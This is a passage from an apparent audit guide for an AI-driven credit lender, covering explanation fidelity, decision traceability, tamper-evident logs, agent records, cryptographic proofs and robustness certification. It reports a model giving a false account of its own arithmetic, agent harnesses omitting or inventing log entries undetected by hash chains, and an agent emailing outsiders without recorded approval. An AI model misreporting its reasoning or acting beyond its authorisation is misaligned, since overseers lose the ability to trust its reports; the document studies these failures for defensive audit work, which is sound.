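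Interpretability tools examine a model's internal calculations instead of its own description of them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught at school of carrying the 1. The researchers checked their explanation of the calculation by changing internal signals and observing the effect on the output.

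Such tools can show that a stated explanation is false, which cannot be done by reading the text alone. Judging by that study, they cannot yet provide routine audit evidence, because the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. They also need access to the model's internals, which the lender lacks because it rents its language model, so only the supplier could do this work.

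### Whether applicants can use the explanation

Companies often measure comprehension by asking customers whether a letter was clear, but these surveys are weak evidence that applicants understand their letters. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), participants saw explanations from five methods and then tried to predict what the model would do. Few of the methods clearly helped, and participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones had helped them.

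Showing people more of the model does not necessarily help either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Seeing a simple model's workings helped participants predict its output, but seeing a model's workings also made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The lender should therefore test each use of the letter separately, since an applicant may be able to repeat the reason for a refusal and still fail to notice that the debt figure is wrong.

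A suitable test would use people who resemble the lender's applicants, including some who read with difficulty or have a different first language. Each person gets an invented application and the letter the lender would send. They identify the main reason for the decision, look for a planted error in the entries, and choose which of three changes would have led to a different decision. The auditor checks that choice by running the three changes through the lender's software. If 52 of 60 people (87%) choose correctly, the margin of error runs from about 76% to 93%. The lender should set the pass mark before the test, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.

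These results don't measure fidelity. Unless the auditor scores the answers against the model, a false letter that gives one simple reason could easily score higher than a true letter that gives three.

### Scoring explanations in production

*TRACE* proposes measuring explanations continuously, whereas the tests above describe a system at one time. Pathak applied it for a year to a bank's fraud detection model, which processed 50,000 transactions a day. Each week he sampled 500 decisions and scored their explanations. Half the score depends on how much of the prediction the eight most important input features account for, 30% on whether two explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, rank the features alike, and 20% on whether similar decisions get similar explanations from week to week. His main measure, the Explainability Debt Score, is the share of sampled decisions whose explanations score below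 a chosen threshold.

The figure rose from 0.11 to 0.23 over the year while the model's accuracy stayed the same, which shows that explanations can get worse without any change in the usual performance measures. Pathak also scores high-value transactions separately, for the same reason that the lender should look at its refusals separately.

However, the score does not measure fidelity, because two methods can agree on a wrong explanation and a wrong explanation can be stable. *TRACE* includes a monthly check of whether experts accept the explanations, but the case study gives no results for it. Expert acceptance also would not show that customers understood the explanations.

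The figures are also inconsistent. Pathak reports that the score rose by 0.008 a week and that this trend predicted the failure six months ahead, but an increase of 0.12 over 51 weeks is only about 0.0024 a week. At 0.008 a week, the score of 0.17 in week 26 would have reached the limit of 0.25 in week 36, not in week 50 as he predicted. The score never reached the limit. It was 0.23 on the day of the audit that he counts as the breach. The headline figure does not measure the share of all the bank's decisions that fell below the threshold, because he deliberately drew 40% of each weekly sample from transactions above $10,000, which made up 12% of the volume, and his formula does not correct for this.

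He links the score to Article 13 of the AI Act, which he says has applied since August 2026. The article does not apply yet, and it concerns information for deployers rather than for refused customers. An auditor should not accept a *TRACE* score as evidence of compliance, but the lender could borrow the design. It could run the deletion and counterfactual tests on a weekly sample of refusals and plot the share that fail.

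### Whether to insist on an interpretable model

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explaining black box models is the wrong approach for serious decisions. An explanation that matched a model completely would be the model, she argues, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong in one case out of ten, the person reading it cannot tell whether theirs is that case. Rudin also denies that complicated models are generally more accurate on well-organised data with meaningful entries. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO required a complicated model and an explanation of it. Her team submitted an interpretable model instead and reported that it was about as accurate as the complicated ones.

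Other evidence somewhat favours more complicated models. Lessmann and colleagues (2015) compared 41 methods on eight sets of credit data and found that several predicted default better than logistic regression, the usual basis for scorecards. A less accurate model also harms people by refusing some who would have repaid and lending to others who cannot afford the loan. Defenders of tested explanations can add that the law requires understandable reasons but not a particular kind of model. A counterfactual that the lender has run through its own software is true of the decision, however complicated the model is.

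That last argument is sound, but it applies to only one kind of explanation. A verified counterfactual shows the applicant what would have changed the outcome, but not how the model weighed the entries, so it may not meet the CJEU's requirement to explain how the lender used the data.

For a lender with a few dozen entries per applicant, Rudin's position seems the better starting point. The lender can build the best possible scorecard from the same data and compare it with the complicated model on applicants whose data was not used to train either model. If the complicated model is hardly more accurate, the lender has little reason to accept the extra risk of wrong explanations. If it prevents many wrong refusals, the lender has a case for keeping it and testing its explanations heavily. An auditor can't make this choice for the lender, but can ask to see the comparison.

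The lender could also replace the language model that writes the letters with a fixed sentence for each reason. This would make the letters duller, but it would prevent the model from misreporting high debt as low income.

### A minimum set of evidence for the lender

Before testing, the lender should write down what it means by a "reason", which comparison its attributions use, and which versions of the scoring model, the second program and the language model the evidence covers. The auditor can then ask for the following.

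| Claim | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| The list of reasons matches the scoring model | Deletion tests on all refusals in the period, with unlisted entries for comparison; a randomisation test for each model version; repeated runs with different seeds on a few hundred refusals |
| Stated changes would alter the decision | Every stated change, run through the complete decision software |
| The letter matches the list | A random sample of refusal letters from a complete list, compared with the reasons behind them; 299 letters without an error support a claim of 99% |
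| Applicants can use the letter | A comprehension test on people like the lender's applicants, scored against the software's actual decisions |
| The lender meets its legal duty | A check that every refusal letter contains the required notices; the replies to applicants who asked for an explanation or a review; any refusal to disclose, with the reason |

If the lender uses a scorecard, recalculating every score can replace the randomisation test and the repeated runs. If it uses a surrogate, it must also report how often the surrogate's decisions match the system's among refusals.

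The lender should break down the results for groups in which explanations are likely to be worse, such as applicants with a short credit history. A 2% failure rate across all refusals could hide a 20% rate among those applicants. The lender also has to keep each letter and the list it was based on, or the auditor will have nothing to compare.

Most of these checks take little work because software can run them on every refusal. They also identify the cases that fail, so if a stated change does not alter the decision for 37 applicants, the lender can send those applicants a corrected letter.

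## Evidence that decisions can be traced

To correct those 37 letters, the lender first has to find the records behind them. Suppose one letter went to an applicant refused in March 2026, who complains in November that she had repaid most of her debt by February. The auditor needs to know which debt figure the scoring model received, who supplied it, which version of the model used it, and whether a reviewer saw the case. Different teams and companies hold these records, so the auditor has to connect them.

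### The records behind one refusal

The chain starts with the past loans that the lender used to train the model and ends with what happened to the applicant.

| Link | Record that supports it | What the auditor should find there |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Lineage record | Which past loans and bureau files the lender used, and when it obtained them |
| Processing | Lineage record and versioned code | Which loans staff removed and how they filled gaps |
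| Training run | Run log | The data, program, settings and random seed that produced the model |
| Model version | Signed model file and AI bill of materials | The exact model file and the components it depends on |
| Configuration and prompt | Change log | The cut-off and the instructions to the language model on that day |
| Input | Decision log | The applicant's entries as the model received them |
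| Output | Decision log | The estimate, the decision, the list of reasons and the letter |
| Human action | Case record | Who reviewed the application, what they saw and what they did |
| Effect | Email delivery log and loan accounts | Whether the letter arrived and whether the lender paid out a loan |

A lineage record lists the sources of a dataset and each step that changed it. It can identify each version of the data by a hash, a short string that a standard function calculates from a file's contents. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the run log contains the hashes of the training data and the finished model, the auditor can recalculate both from the stored files. If they match, the stored files are the ones recorded in the log. The auditor would have to repeat the training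 to confirm that this data produced this model.

An AI bill of materials lists a system's components, such as datasets, models and software libraries, with their versions. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that writes this list automatically during training and records hashes of the data and the model. In the paper's credit-scoring example, the list contains one main software library and 12 packages. Such a list helps when someone discovers a fault in a library, but the lender's list should also name the rented language model.

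The lender signs a model file by using a secret key to produce a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. The signature does not show which file the server loaded in March, so the decision log should record the loaded model's hash with every score.

The cut-off and the prompt need the same care, because changing one sentence in the prompt can alter every letter. In *Statement 4* of its technical standard for AI, the Australian government suggests that agencies record who changed a system, under what authority and why. The authority and the reason are easy to forget, since software usually records only the account and the time.

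The lender has to store the inputs the model received at the time. The log might show that the bureau sent a debt of €14,000 on 3 March because it had not yet recorded the applicant's repayment. In that case, the model worked correctly on outdated data. If the lender had kept only her name and looked her up again in November, it would have found the corrected figure and been unable to explain the refusal.

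Article 12 of the AI Act lets providers decide most of what their logs contain. The planned international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, will give more detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard reached its final-draft stage in the spring of 2026, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the ballot opened on 28 August. VDE notes that the draft European standard on logging refers to ISO/IEC 24970.

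An earlier draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), groups the events that trigger a log entry into normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Providers must justify their choice of events to log and the accuracy of their timestamps. But logs must link one event to another only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. A lender could therefore follow the draft and still be unable to link a score to its letter, so an auditor should make that link a separate criterion.

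An experiment in *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) shows how much these connections matter. A language model audited 44 runs of a system that develops trading strategies. When the files were organised by stage and linked, the model found all the requested evidence, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. When the same files were unorganised, it found 43% of the evidence, and no decision could be replayed. A person with more time might have done better, but an auditor reviewing 4,000 refusals also has limited time.

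### Two tests in opposite directions

Auditors need to test the decision log in both directions, because starting from the log reveals different faults than starting from another source.

To test existence, the auditor draws entries from the log and looks for the real decision behind each one. For each refusal, there should be an application from a real person, a letter recorded in the email provider's delivery log and no loan in the accounts. This can reveal invented entries, duplicates and test cases that engineers left in the log.

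The auditor tests the log's completeness by starting with real decisions and looking for their entries, which can reveal refusals that were never logged. The credit bureau's invoice is a good source because the lender did not write it. Suppose the bureau charged for 40,310 enquiries between January and June, but the log contains 40,000 applications. If the lender shows that 240 of the extra enquiries were for people who withdrew before a decision and 55 were repeats, 15 decisions have no log entry.

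The auditor should match individual cases rather than totals, because 15 missing entries and 15 invented ones would leave the total unchanged. Software can match all 40,310 cases, so the auditor does not need to sample them. If the audited system refuses some people before it contacts the bureau, for example because they are under 18, the invoice will not include them, and the auditor will need another source, such as the web server's list of submitted forms.

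Zhao proves that an outside source of this kind is necessary. Suppose the auditor has only the lender's log, which contains refusals A and B. In one history, these were the only refusals, and both followed the lender's policy. In another, the lender also refused C, against its policy, and did not log it. The log is the same in both histories, so the auditor must reach the same conclusion in both. "Every refusal followed the policy" is true in the first history but false in the second, so the auditor cannot safely confirm it. The proof assumes that the audited party can leave entries out and that independent sources are accurate.

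Zhao counts a claim about every decision as supported only if the evidence covers every decision and each one complies. If the evidence neither supports the claim nor proves a violation, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. If the lender lost its log for one hour in March while moving to new storage, the auditor should report the loss as a record-keeping fault and not assume that the refusals in that hour broke the policy.

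### Running a decision again

An auditor can also rerun a sample of logged decisions using the recorded model version and settings. If a result differs, the log may have stored a rounded income, or the software may apply an undocumented rule. If the result is the same, the record is good enough to reconstruct the decision, although the decision may still be wrong.

The lender's scoring model should give almost exactly the same estimate every time. Tiny differences can arise because computers round numbers during a calculation, so the order of the steps can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6.

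In a language model, such rounding differences can change a word, and then everything that follows it. Many systems also choose each word partly at random. A fixed random seed makes those choices repeatable but does not remove the rounding differences. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the calculations. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers, even though the model always picked the word it rated most likely.

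Software that avoids the batch effect exists, but it is slower. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, one task took 42 seconds instead of 26. The software also gives identical results only on the same kind of hardware with the same program. If the supplier has withdrawn the model that wrote the March letter, the auditor cannot regenerate the letter.

The auditor therefore needs a tolerance, and should set it before seeing the results. Karvonen and colleagues run the correct model on trusted machines, measure how much its outputs vary, and flag only results outside that range. For the scoring model, the lender could rerun 1,000 applications on each approved type of machine. If the estimates never differ by more than 0.00001 percentage points, a tolerance of 0.0001 percentage points is easy to defend. The decision should match in every sampled case unless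 the estimate is so close to the cut-off that rounding could change the decision. The auditor should examine any such case individually.

For the letters, comparing content is more sensible than comparing wording. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, measured both on financial tasks. With random choice switched off, two small models gave identical text in all 16 runs of a task, while a model with 120 billion parameters was consistent in only 12.5% of runs. The laws described earlier do not require identical outputs, although Khatchadourian and Franco say that regulators demand them. Their measure of content compares the sources cited and the figures, and allows figures to differ by 5%, a tolerance they take from accounting. That would be far too loose for the lender, since a debt of €14,000 could become €14,600. A repeated letter should give the same reasons, figures and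 legal notices, but it can phrase them differently.

A closer comparison can also reveal whether a supplier has changed the model without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues gave the provider and the checker the same random seed, and more than 98% of the tokens (words or parts of words) matched. Their method reliably detected a heavily compressed copy of a model from 300 tokens. A wide tolerance makes the method less sensitive. For example, a small increase in one model's randomness setting became harder to detect when they accepted results from two types of graphics processor. The checker must also be able to run the model, so the lender's auditor cannot do the check alone if the supplier keeps the model secret.

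### Hash chains and signatures

Repeating a decision from the log is useful only if nobody has altered the log since. A hash chain can help to show this. For each new record, the software calculates

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i)

where r_i is the new record, h_(i−1) is the hash stored with the previous one, ‖ means joining the two end to end, and H is the hash function. The first record uses a fixed starting value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version in which each entry also names the model, dataset and deployment, so an auditor can check the chain and then filter the log for one model's history.

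If someone changes the debt figure in record 1,200 of the lender's 4,000 refusals, that record's hash no longer matches. If the person replaces that hash too, record 1,201 no longer matches, and so on through record 4,000.

However, an administrator who controls the whole log can change a record and recalculate every later hash. The administrator can also delete the last 100 records, because the first 3,900 still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes this weakness in its own audit log. The lender can prevent both through anchoring, which means sending the latest hash and the number of records to an outsider, such as the auditor, every evening. An administrator can then rewrite only records logged since the last anchor. A signature shows whose key approved the log, but without an anchor the lender could alter the log and sign it again.

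A log protected against later changes can still be false from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* on an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software tools. The program that runs the agent also writes its log. The researchers made this program omit one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The log's hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the log after the program wrote it.

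Some recording systems are explicitly not designed to ensure completeness, including *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains with outside anchoring. If the lender offers a "tamper-proof" log as evidence that it recorded every refusal, the auditor should still compare the log with the bureau's invoice.

### When agents act for the lender

Suppose the lender now lets an AI agent handle complaints. The agent reads the applicant's file, asks a supplier's agent to check a bank statement, and emails a reply. Handling a complaint this way may take a dozen steps across several companies, whereas a refusal happens in one program. Some of those steps may leave no record outside the agent's own log.

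Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Logs also had gaps when nobody had tampered with them. When a model requested several tools at once, a widely used program called SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, rejected requests were missing from 19 logs, although each log looked complete.

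Careful reading often fails to detect an altered log. Dai and colleagues altered 115 logs in one place each. Of the models they tested, the one that best distinguished altered logs from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the clean ones. A panel of people flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers then kept a second log outside the agent's program, at the points where the program contacted the model and the tools. Checking each log against the other caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. These were programming tasks in a research environment, but the lender could get a similar second log from its email system, which handles every reply the agent sends.

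The auditor also has to establish who authorised the agent. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve each recipient and attachment in advance, and a separate authorisation server records the approval. One email goes to a press address after somebody clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log contains no approval for it, so the email breaks the policy. The click shows only that the agent's own software recorded a confirmation under somebody's account.

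In another of Zhao's examples, the mail system shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. Because people also use the account, nobody can tell whether the agent sent the fourth. The lender should therefore give each agent its own account and record the agent's version. Each approval should specify the complaint, the recipient and the hash of the reply, so that the agent cannot use it for a different reply. One approval can cover a batch, which may be better than asking a reviewer to approve a hundred replies separately.

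Tracing is harder once one agent passes work to another. The lender's log might show that its agent sent a bank statement to the supplier and received the answer "income not confirmed", but it would not show whether the supplier's agent misread the statement or passed it to a third company. Zhao leaves responsibility across chains of agents to future work. Each request should carry the complaint number, the identity of the agent making it and the limits of that agent's authority. The supplier should store the same number with its own model version and actions, and the contract should let the auditor see those records. If the supplier refuses access, the auditor should state the last step the available records cover.

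### Proof that a computation took place

Cryptography may provide some of the evidence missing from suppliers. A zero-knowledge proof lets a supplier show that a specific model produced an output from a given input, without revealing the model. The supplier publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one fixed set of parameters. It then attaches a proof to each output, which anyone can check in seconds or less.

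Producing the proof takes much more computation. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) collected the figures developers report, but they warn against comparing them directly because the systems differ in hardware, security level and precision.

| What the proof covers | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds on one graphics processor |
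| A whole generated text | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Up to 174 tokens a minute |
| Generated text | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second |
| One step of fine-tuning (further training) | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself |
| Most of one 512-token pass, to check a trained model on inputs the auditor chose | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

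The figure for Gemma 4 comes from the company Attestable and is far better than the others. If other suppliers can match it, they could attach a proof to every letter. At 803 seconds per letter, proofs for all 4,000 refusals would occupy one processor for about 37 days, and proofs for a random sample of 299 would take just under three days.

Faster methods give weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the supplier commits to the model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and later reveals some of them. An older system took 388 seconds to prove the same model's computation. The new proof is larger, about 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB, and it relies on an assumption about how models' internal values differ rather than on standard cryptographic assumptions. Secure hardware is also fast, but the auditor has to trust its manufacturer.

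A proof covers only the computation. It would have confirmed that the March refusal followed from a debt of €14,000, even though the applicant no longer owed that much. The auditor must also check that the supplier's commitment belongs to the model version the lender tested. The lender has little use for such proofs for its own scoring model, because it can give the auditor the model to rerun under a confidentiality agreement.

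### From a policy to a test result

The records discussed so far connect a decision to the model that made it. An auditor also needs to connect the lender's tests to the policies behind them. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues propose using OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, for this. NIST developed the format so that software can read security requirements and test results. FedRAMP, the US government's cloud security programme, requires it.

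They add 16 fields for AI, some of which link each control to a policy, an objective, a risk and a treatment for that risk. For the lender's income test, the chain could look like this:

1. **Policy:** applicants in the same financial position get the same decision.
2. **Risk:** a small error in declared income changes the decision.
3. **Treatment:** engineers test every version before release.
4. **Control:** at least 99% of decisions stay the same when income changes by up to 2%, with the reason for choosing 99%.
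5. **Result:** 99.3% for version 4.2, with the date and the hashes of the model and the test data.

An auditor can search such files automatically for releases without a result, risks without a control and thresholds without a reason. The lender could also use one file for several legal frameworks.

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tested the format on a credit-scoring model and a medical imaging model, but not on a language model. Ugarte founded the company that makes the software. The credit example used a public set of 1,000 loans and applied five controls to the data and the trained model. The software recorded a failure for age, where the measured ratio was 0.286 against a minimum of 0.50, and created a task to correct it.

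The gender result shows why the auditor still has to check the numbers. The control requires a ratio of at least 0.80, following a US rule of thumb that each group's success rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. The results table reports a ratio of 0.818, which passes, but the text gives rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, and a ratio of 0.787, which would fail.

Both figures may also measure the wrong thing. The two rates appear to be shares of bad loans, because they lie on either side of 30%, the share of bad loans in the whole dataset. The rule compares rates of favourable outcomes, for which the ratio would be about 0.90. A file can therefore have the correct format and every required link but still contain a wrong result. The auditor should recalculate at least the most important results.

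### How long to keep the records

The records that make a decision easier to trace also add to the personal data the lender holds. The decision log contains incomes, debts and missed payments, and applicants may mention an illness or a divorce in a complaint. The GDPR does not allow the lender to keep such data longer than its purpose requires.

Article 19 of the AI Act will require providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The six-month minimum would be too short for the applicant refused in March, because the lender could delete her record in September, two months before she complains. It would be better to keep the logs for as long as applicants can complain or go to court, which depends on national law. The lender also needs to keep the model file and the prompt for that long,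 or nobody will be able to repeat the decision.

The lender does not have to keep all its logs in readable form. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 from CEN-CENELEC requires providers to document their retention policies and justify any limits they place on logging for privacy reasons. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of each entry and can reveal single entries to an auditor. If the lender encrypts each applicant's entries with a separate key and builds the hash chain from the encrypted text, it can later destroy an applicant's key without breaking the chain. The auditor could still see that the entries existed but could not read them.

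Hashing personal data does not always conceal it. Someone who finds the hash of an income can hash every plausible income until one matches. The lender can prevent this by adding a long random value to each income before hashing it and storing that value separately. For a second log, such as the email system's record of the agent's replies, Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to check the claim. The recipient, the time and the hash of the reply would usually be enough.

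Old training data is harder to justify keeping, because it describes thousands of people who have no complaint. The lender could delete it once it has served its purpose, and keep the lineage record and the hashes. An auditor could still see what the lender recorded about the data, but could no longer repeat the training or look for errors in the original loans. Any audit that needs the data itself has to happen before the lender deletes it.

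## Evidence that a system is robust

A robustness claim covers how the lender's system would behave if the applications it received, or the conditions around them, were different. Records show only how the system treated the applications it did receive, so an auditor can check the claim only by testing or mathematical analysis. The results hold only for the conditions examined. ISO/IEC (2023), in its standard on formal methods for neural networks, calls robustness "inseparable from the domain" in which a network operates, meaning the set of inputs the network is meant to handle.

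The lender's domain might be applications from adults who live in one country and have a credit history there. An application with a mistyped income is still inside this domain, but one from someone who arrived last month and has no credit history is outside it. A draft of a later part of the same series (ISO/IEC, 2025) gives the example of a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany. Background noise tests the recogniser inside its domain and Austrian German tests it outside, so good results with noise are little evidence of how well it handles Austrian speakers.

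### Accidents and attacks

Robustness covers both accidents, such as typing errors or a lost connection to the credit bureau, and deliberate attacks, but the same failure rate has different consequences for each. If 1% of typing errors change a decision, about one in a hundred applicants who make one is affected. An attacker can keep trying, so if 1% of attempts succeed, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures.

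The lender's income test is evidence that the system is robust to small mistakes in reported income, but it doesn't show whether the system is robust to lies, because an applicant who lies can choose how much to misstate her income.

### Held-out tests

A held-out test runs the model on cases that its developers did not use to train it. The auditor can then repeat the test under changed conditions and measure how far performance drops. ISO/IEC's draft requires the organisation to set the largest acceptable drop before the assessment. It also recommends keeping the test data independent of the training data in meaning as well as in form. For example, if a customer's first loan is in the training data and her second is in the test data, the test is easier than one that uses only new customers.

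Lenders have a particular problem with such tests, because they only learn whether applicants repay if they lend to them. Nobody knows how many of the 4,000 applicants refused in the first half of the year would have repaid. The held-out accuracy of version 4.2 is therefore measured only on applicants the lender accepted, and may be wrong for the ones it refused.

The income test avoids this problem by comparing two decisions by the same model, so it needs no information about repayment. In that test, 70 of the 10,000 decisions changed. If the engineers drew those applications at random from the 40,000 received, the 95% confidence interval for the share of changed decisions runs from about 0.55% to 0.88%. The whole interval is below 1%, which supports the claim that at least 99% of decisions stay the same.

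If the engineers had tested 1,000 applications and found 7 changes, they would have reported the same 0.7%, but the interval would have run from about 0.3% to 1.4%, and the claim would have remained unproven. Under ISO/IEC's draft, a system counts as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. The draft does not say that the whole interval must be below it, but an auditor should still ask for the interval.

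An average can also hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 applicants were self-employed, and 30 of the 70 changed decisions were theirs. The rate is 5% for them and 0.4% for everyone else. ISO/IEC's draft requires the organisation to check each part of the domain against its own threshold and to justify how it divides the domain. The lender should choose the groups before it sees the results, because otherwise it could choose groups that hide the higher rate.

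### Stress tests

In a stress test, engineers impose rare or severe conditions. They might start by changing the mix of applicants. Suppose 3% of salaried borrowers and 9% of self-employed borrowers default, and one borrower in ten is self-employed. The overall default rate is 3.6%. If an advertising campaign raises the self-employed share to four in ten, the overall rate rises to 5.4%, even though the model and each group's default rate are unchanged.

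The lender can work that out on paper, but only while the rates within each group stay the same. In a recession, salaried people lose their jobs, and an income that used to indicate a safe borrower no longer does. The engineers could run version 4.2 on loans from an earlier recession, if the lender still has the data. A good result would show that the model could have worked in that recession, but the next one may affect different occupations.

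The engineers can test how the system handles a failed dependency by cutting the connection to the credit bureau in a copy of the system. Suppose the software then fills the empty payment history with zeros, and the scoring model treats these as a record without missed payments. The lender would approve people it would normally refuse. Testing the scoring model alone could not reveal this fault, because the model processes the zeros correctly. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend reproducing suspected failures across the parts of a system and stating which interactions remain untested.

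A robust system can leave some problems to a person. The lender could make the software detect a missing history and send the application to a reviewer. The test would then measure how often the software detects the gap. If the engineers removed the history from 1,000 applications and 985 reached a reviewer, the auditor should look for a pattern in the other 15.

Problems can also coincide, so ISO/IEC's draft requires tests of meaningful combinations. Ten conditions make 45 pairs, and few organisations will test every pair at several levels of severity, so the lender should explain which combinations it chose. For example, it could sensibly test a bureau failure together with a sudden rise in applications, because heavy traffic could cause both.

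### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning about the model to cover every value in a range at once, whereas the engineers in the income test tried particular values.

The main international guidance is the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. The first part (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report on existing methods. The second, from 2023, covers formal methods, and the third will cover statistical methods. Voting on the draft of the third part closed on 28 April 2026, and the ISO/IEC catalogue still lists it as under development. If the lender's scoring model consists of decision trees, the series does not strictly apply to it, though much of the reasoning does.

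To verify that a model meets a requirement, an engineer describes the model as a mathematical function, writes the requirement as a statement that is either true or false, and runs a program that tries to prove the statement. The program returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

A very small network is enough to show how this works. Suppose an applicant declares a monthly income of €2,000 and all her other entries are fixed. With income x in thousands of euros, a change of up to 2% puts x between 1.96 and 2.04. The network calculates two intermediate values, and replaces either with zero if it is negative:

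a = 5x − 9 and b = 4x − 7

It then estimates her probability of default, in per cent, as 14.7 − a + b. The lender's software sends applications with estimates between 13% and 15% to a reviewer and declines those with higher estimates.

A quick method works out the range of each value separately. Here a lies between 0.80 and 1.20, and b lies between 0.84 and 1.16. The highest estimate these ranges allow is 14.7 − 0.80 + 1.16 = 15.06, which is above the cut-off, so the method cannot prove that the application still goes to a reviewer.

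But a is at its lowest only when income is at its lowest, and b is then at its lowest too. The true maximum is 14.7 − 0.80 + 0.84 = 14.74, so the decision never changes. A more exact method would track this connection and prove that the decision never changes, but it would need more computation. On large networks, exact methods can take too long and quick ones can give bounds too loose to prove robustness, so an inconclusive result is not evidence of a fault.

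Such a proof is stronger than any number of tests because it covers every income between €1,960 and €2,040, but it applies to only one applicant. ISO/IEC (2023) calls this a local property and warns that the guarantee does not extend to other samples. The lender could run the program on all 40,000 past applications and report the share for which it found a proof, but new applicants would need new proofs. If the program is fast enough, the lender could run it on each new application and send unproven cases to a reviewer.

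A global property holds for every possible input. For example, the lender might try to prove that an additional missed payment never lowers the estimated risk, whatever the other entries are. ISO/IEC notes that global properties are easier to specify when each input has a clear meaning, as in systems that prevent aircraft collisions. Loan entries also have clear meanings. The language model is a poor candidate for this kind of proof because it is hard to specify what makes a letter acceptable.

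The auditor also has to check that the proof applies to the deployed version of the model. Engineers often store a model's parameters with fewer digits to make it run faster, and ISO/IEC's draft recommends checking whether the model still meets the robustness thresholds after such a change. Even then, the proof covers only the model, so it would not rule out errors in the surrounding software, such as filling in a missing payment history with zeros.

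### Statistical certificates

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee for models that are too large for exact verification. It uses random samples, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

The method starts with an ordinary classifier and one input. A program makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and records the classifier's answer for every copy. The most common answer becomes the answer of a new, "smoothed" classifier. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the smoothed answer stays the same for every change to the input smaller than

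R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

Here p_A is a lower confidence bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). When the input moves by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. In the worst case, it moves straight towards the region where the classifier gives a different answer. The share of copies with the original answer then falls to

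Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

In the example, a distance of 0.3 reduces the share from 90% to about 75%, and a distance of 0.64 reduces it to 50%, so the original answer keeps its majority up to 0.64. The paper also proves that no larger radius can be guaranteed if p_A is all that is known about the classifier.

More noise does not always give a larger radius, because it also makes the answers less consistent:

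| Noise, σ | Lower bound, p_A | Certified radius, R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

The program estimates p_A from a sample because nobody can try every possible noisy copy. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes the usual calculation, a one-sided exact confidence bound. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. If about 90,300 of those copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p_A is 0.9. If the lower bound is 0.5 or less, the program issues no certificate.

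Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so if the lender certified all 40,000 applications this way, up to 40 certificates could be false on average. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier. If the lender certifies that version but keeps using the faster original, the certificates do not apply to the decisions applicants receive.

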